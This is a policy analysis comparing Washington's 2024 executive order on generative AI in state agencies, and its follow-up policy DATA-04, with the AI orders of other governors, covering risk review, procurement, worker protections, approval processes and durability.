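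Agencies must consider whether a system is high-risk during their regular security risk assessments, so tools already in use will eventually get a rating. But the AIRA is due "prior to implementing" a high-risk system. DATA-04 does not explicitly require one for a system that has been running for years, though completing one would be sensible.

The adoption plan for high-risk generative systems goes well beyond the order. The agency has to set out its goals, measures of success, controls for bias and unequal effects on vulnerable communities, and data quality standards. It also has to consider the environmental impact and check at least once a year for errors, bias and unintended consequences. The yearly check may be the most valuable requirement, because accuracy and bias were among the most common worries in the Berkeley survey.

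The plan also has to incorporate recommendations from WaTech's 2024 procurement guidelines, which agencies need only "consider" for other AI. DATA-04 doesn't specify which recommendations, so an agency could probably leave out the expensive ones, such as independent audits.

Inslee's order did not require agencies to notify people about AI or offer them a human alternative. DATA-04 partly fills both gaps. It requires agencies to be transparent about processing personal information with AI, but a general privacy notice can be enough, so a person refused benefits might not learn that AI played a part in the decision. People affected by a high-risk generative system should be able to opt out, unless the agency documents why this would place an undue burden on it. An agency using the benefits tool from the previous section could write that a separate manual process would cost too much. The policy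 does not require the agency to publish that reason or have anyone outside the agency approve it. Agencies also have to consider whether due process rights are appropriate and, if so, create a process for human review.

Union-represented workers gain one notable protection, because their agency's internal AI policy must state that their collective bargaining agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. If a union negotiates a stronger rule on human review, for example, the agency can't use its own AI policy to avoid it. The protection depends on what the contract says, though, and state law still limits how far unions can bargain over the choice of technology.

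In 2026, WaTech followed the policy with an 18-month plan, *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap*. The plan has three goals: better public services, a workforce that can use AI effectively, and trusted AI across government. More than 35 agencies took part in workshops and other planning. WaTech wants agencies to move faster on low-risk uses and review high-risk ones more closely. It also added "meaningful human oversight" to the eight AI principles in its 2024 report. WaTech still plans to develop secure environments, which suggests that the sandbox work was unfinished or needed to grow.

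### The nine tasks and the order's status

Five of the order's nine tasks have a published result. WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI* lists the report on possible projects, the procurement guidelines, the risk guidance, the guidelines on vulnerable communities and the workforce report. All five date from the month they were due.

The page does not list the training plan, the contract templates, the accountability framework or the research partnerships. Other agencies led those four tasks, so they may have finished the work without WaTech posting it. But DATA-04, the state's main AI policy, does not mention them either, although it cites the procurement and risk guidance and sets rules for both training and contracts. It is therefore unclear whether the agencies finished the four tasks.

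Governor Bob Ferguson, who succeeded Inslee in January 2025, does not appear to have changed the order. *Executive Orders*, from the Washington Governor's Office, lists 18 Ferguson orders up to November 2026. Judging by their titles, none is about AI, and the closest are on data centers and customer service. The list omits Inslee's orders, so it doesn't show whether Executive Order 24-01 is still active. DATA-04 is better evidence that it is, because WaTech issued that policy under Ferguson and it cites the order as a basis for both the AIRA and the vendor certificate. DATA-04 is a separate technology policy, so it would probably remain in effect even if Ferguson withdrew the order.

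Earlier, as attorney general, Ferguson proposed a state AI task force to advise legislators, according to The Seattle Medium's *Legislature Adopts Ferguson's Proposal To Launch Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is separate from the order. It released its final report in July 2026 with 11 policy recommendations, according to Brewer (2026), in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*.

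Federal action since 2025 seems to have left Washington's order intact. The December 2025 presidential order is unlikely to target either Washington's order or DATA-04, since neither is a statute. The state is more exposed to changes in the NIST framework. DATA-04 requires vendors to certify that their governance is consistent with that framework but doesn't specify a version, so if NIST rewrote it, what vendors certify could change without any decision by the state.

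## How does the order compare with those of other governors?

Governors in California, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia signed orders on AI in state government in the five months before Inslee signed Executive Order 24-01. Maryland Governor Wes Moore created an AI subcabinet to plan guardrails for agencies, Golden reported. The table compares the other three orders with Washington's.

| | Washington 24-01 | California N-12-23 | Pennsylvania 2023-19 | Virginia 30 |
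|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 30 January 2024 | 6 September 2023 | 20 September 2023 | 18 January 2024 |
| AI covered | Generative | Generative | Generative | Most machine learning, including generative |
| In charge | Existing agencies, mainly WaTech | Existing agencies, mainly the Government Operations Agency | Office of Administration, advised by a new board | Existing technology agency and cabinet secretaries, with a new advisory task force |
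| Risk assessment | Guidance for high-risk systems | Guidelines that include high-risk uses, plus an inventory of them | Board reviews requests for bias and security | Required before purchase and use |
| Vendor duties | Certificate for high-risk systems | Updated contract terms | Procurement recommendations only | Suppliers follow the state's technology standards |
| Equity review | Guidelines on vulnerable communities, and a framework led by the Office of Equity | Guidelines on vulnerable communities | Agencies test for bias | People check outcomes for bias |
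| Worker consultation | On the workforce study | On most guidelines, training and pilots | Labor organizations can give the board input | Not among the five directives |
| Pilots | A plan for pilots | Every agency considers them, with sandboxes for testing | None required | $600,000 proposed in the governor's budget |
| Deadlines | September 2024 to January 2025 | November 2023 to January 2025 | None | October 2024 for law enforcement standards |

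### What Washington took from California

Inslee's drafters almost certainly worked from Governor Gavin Newsom's order. The State of California's *Executive order* describes the state workforce as "vital to California's continued prosperity" and seeks to use generative AI for workers' benefit. Chapman-See quotes nearly the same sentence from Inslee's order, which names Washington instead and adds the words "in an ethical and equitable way". In both orders, the guidelines on vulnerable communities "shall inform whether and how" an agency deploys a tool.

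Most of the tasks in the two orders also match. Both governors asked for a report on promising uses, procurement guidelines based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework, new contract terms, training, and a study of the effect on state workers. Both also asked for research partnerships, although Newsom named Berkeley and Stanford as partners while Inslee left the choice open.

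Washington added the vendor certificate and a list of what a risk assessment must cover. It also gave the Office of Equity a leading role and named Tribal governments as partners, neither of which California did.

Washington's order left out some provisions that would have been useful. Newsom gave agencies 60 days to list their high-risk uses of generative AI and appoint a senior manager to keep the list current. Inslee's order required no inventory, and OFM had no list to work from when it studied the workforce later that year. California's technology department also had to set up sandboxes by March 2024, whereas WaTech proposed one only after a pilot had shown that agencies needed it.

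Unlike the orders in California, Pennsylvania and Virginia, Washington's order doesn't require its rules to cover disclosure. California's procurement guidelines had to cover notices for AI-generated material, and Pennsylvania and Virginia wanted agencies to disclose their use of AI.

Newsom also gave workers a broader role than Inslee did. California's officials had to consult state employees or their organizations on the procurement guidelines, the guidelines on vulnerable communities and the choice of pilots. Inslee named employee organizations as partners only for the workforce study. Washington's unions later won six months' notice from OFM's 2025 memo, not from the order.

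Newsom ordered a joint analysis of how generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure, with a classified briefing for the governor. Inslee's order has no equivalent, but this omission is easy to defend because the order is about agencies' own use of AI, and the analysis concerns security threats from outsiders.

### Duties on agencies and duties on vendors

California's first procurement rules put most of the work on the agency. They distinguish incidental from intentional generative AI, as WaTech's guidelines later did. For incidental AI, an agency must make an executive responsible for monitoring it, send executives and procurement staff to training, and review its annual staff training and policy, according to Fox Rothschild's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California*, a law firm's summary. For intentional AI, the agency must also identify the need before buying,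 involve the employees who will use the tool, assess the risks, test the model, and set up a team to keep evaluating it.

WaTech recommends many of the same steps, but its 2024 guidelines required only the vendor certificate. An agency buying case-management software with a minor summarizing feature therefore had at least three duties in California and none under Washington's guidelines.

Washington was, however, more than two years ahead on certification. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 30 March 2026, gave two agencies 120 days to recommend certifications that the state might add to its contracting process. Companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against misuse of their technology, including harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. Akin's *Executive Order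 N-5-26* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

California's version looks more useful to a buyer, because a purchasing officer could question a company's written explanation of how it tests for bias, while Washington's certificate confirms that a vendor has a governance program. But Inslee made his version a requirement, whereas Newsom asked only for recommendations.

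Newsom's 2026 order also gives California some independence from federal purchasing decisions. If the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer reviews the decision. If the officer finds it improper, agencies receive guidance on how to keep buying from that company. Washington's order has no similar provision.

### Who approves a new tool

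Inslee's order does not require an agency to get outside approval before using the tool that reads benefits applications and recommends who qualifies. In Pennsylvania and Virginia, the agency would have to submit its plan for review.

A Pennsylvania agency that wanted to use a generative AI tool would ask the Generative AI Governing Board. *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) gives the board twelve members, who meet monthly. They are senior officials or their designees, including the state's heads of technology, privacy and procurement. The board reviews the tool's bias and security, checks the request against ten core values such as accuracy, privacy and transparency, and makes a recommendation. The Secretary of Administration chairs the board and runs the office that receives its advice, so the recommendation probably carries a lot of weight. Labor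 organizations can submit input but have no seat on the board.

Virginia's process is stricter. In the Governor of Virginia's *EO 30*, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all executive branch agencies to follow mandatory standards and an approval process run by the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA). Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis (2024), in *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explained the steps to agencies:

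1. The agency enters the tool in a central registry, including its purpose, inputs, algorithm and data sets.
2. The head of the agency approves the request.
3. VITA reviews it, and the state's chief information officer makes a recommendation.
4. The cabinet secretary responsible for the agency decides.

The first step may be difficult with a commercial model, because vendors often do not disclose those details. According to Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order*, if the secretary approves the benefits tool, the agency must attach a disclaimer to its decisions explaining how far AI was involved. An applicant in Virginia should therefore learn of any part AI played in a refusal, which Inslee's order does not guarantee.

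Virginia's rules also cover more systems and institutions than Washington's. Their definition of AI includes machine learning that makes predictions, so they could cover a tool like Washington's WA ONE, depending on how its developers built it. They apply to existing uses as well as new ones. They also cover public universities, which have a separate registration route, whereas Inslee's order does not cover Washington's universities.

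Youngkin could impose rules immediately because officials had already done much of the work under a September 2023 directive. They published the policy and technology standards with the order. Washington's agencies worked mostly from recommendations until WaTech adopted DATA-04 almost two years later.

Central approval can slow agencies down, though. By January 2026, Virginia's agencies were studying or using AI in more than 120 ways, according to the Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many tools were in regular use. The task force also recommended updating the approval framework so that agencies make "optimal use" of AI, which may mean that the approval process was causing delays.

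### What the pilots can show

Washington's accounts of its two pilots contained no figures on accuracy or time saved. California ran a wider range of pilots. In the March 2026 order, Newsom listed projects on highway congestion, road safety, customer service, rebuilding permits and firefighting, but gave no results. California's 2023 order had already told agencies to measure how pilots affected residents' access to services and employees' work. In Virginia, Youngkin planned to use $600,000 in proposed funds for pilots that would test the new standards, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

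Pennsylvania had a group of state employees try ChatGPT and report how much time it saved them. These reports are good evidence of whether people find a tool helpful, and for which tasks. They are weaker evidence of productivity, because employees have to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool and may not count the extra work it creates for others. If an employee thinks a memo would have taken an hour and finishes it with ChatGPT in 15 minutes, the reported saving is 45 minutes, even if a supervisor then spends half an hour correcting it.

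WaTech's translation example describes a better method, at least in theory, because the agency times the work before it introduces the tool. Adding a quality check would make this a fairly strong test, but Washington hasn't published results from such a test.

### Orders and statutes

A new governor can quickly undo a predecessor's order, as happened recently in Virginia. The state's AI task force published its strategy on 14 January 2026, three days before Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin as governor. On her first day in office, Spanberger rescinded Youngkin's Executive Order 47 on immigration enforcement, according to the Virginia television station WSLS (2026). Executive Order 30, on AI, rests on the same kind of authority and is just as easy to revoke.

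Maryland made its policy harder to undo. Governor Wes Moore signed the AI order on 8 January 2024, two days before the legislature met, and called it "the beginning of our work, not the end", according to Fox 5 DC's *Gov. Wes Moore signs executive order for ethical AI use in Maryland*. That same session, legislators passed a statute on government AI, published as Chapter 496 (State of Maryland, 2024), which adds a subtitle on AI to the state's finance and procurement code. A future governor would have to persuade the legislature to repeal the statute, but could still enforce it half-heartedly or assign few staff to the work.

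Statutes also take longer to update when the technology changes. DATA-04 is something of a compromise. Agencies must follow it, but the state's chief information officer can presumably revise it without a legislative vote, which also makes it easier to weaken.

Newsom has used both executive orders and legislation, increasingly to deal with AI companies as well as state agencies. In 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which sets baseline safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable models. In September 2026 he signed a law on certifying independent organizations to review AI systems for safety risks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists that law among its reasons for further action. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive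 order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). It goes well beyond the state's own use of AI, which was the subject of the 2023 order.

Virginia's later orders dealt with narrower questions. In July 2025, Youngkin told agencies to use AI to help find regulations they could streamline, and in September 2026, Spanberger tightened standards for data centers (Teale, 2026, *Governors take major actions on AI*).

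### The case for and against Washington's approach

The texts suggest a practical reason to use existing agencies. WaTech and DES already ran the state's technology policy and purchasing, so they could start without waiting for a governor to appoint a board. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) also supports the attention to procurement, calling purchasing "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. WaTech published its guidance, so vendors, unions and residents could read what the state was telling agencies to do.

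Washington's equity provisions are more distinctive than its labor provisions. Of the four orders in the table, only Inslee's put an equity office in charge of a task. That is a strength of the design, but WaTech does not list the office's accountability framework as completed.

Castro makes the strongest published case for a different model in *Virginia’s New AI Executive Order Is A Model For Other States*. Castro praised Virginia for combining detailed standards, a clear path to approval and money for pilots, and expected the clear policy to speed up adoption. Washington's order had no such path and no money. Castro wrote soon after Governor Youngkin signed Virginia's order, and so could judge its design but not its results. Castro also wants governments to use more AI, and criticized parts of Virginia's education guidelines as "fear-based".

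Someone mainly worried about harm could also prefer Virginia's order, for nearly opposite reasons, because it covers predictive systems, requires disclosure and puts the final decision outside the agency that wants the tool. They could also see Washington's narrow definition and reliance on recommendations as weaknesses.

Washington's lack of a dedicated board seems a less serious problem than its delay in making the rules binding. Pennsylvania's board can only make recommendations, and Virginia built a mandatory process around an existing technology agency, as Washington could have done with WaTech. The delay is harder to excuse because Virginia published mandatory standards twelve days before Inslee signed the order.
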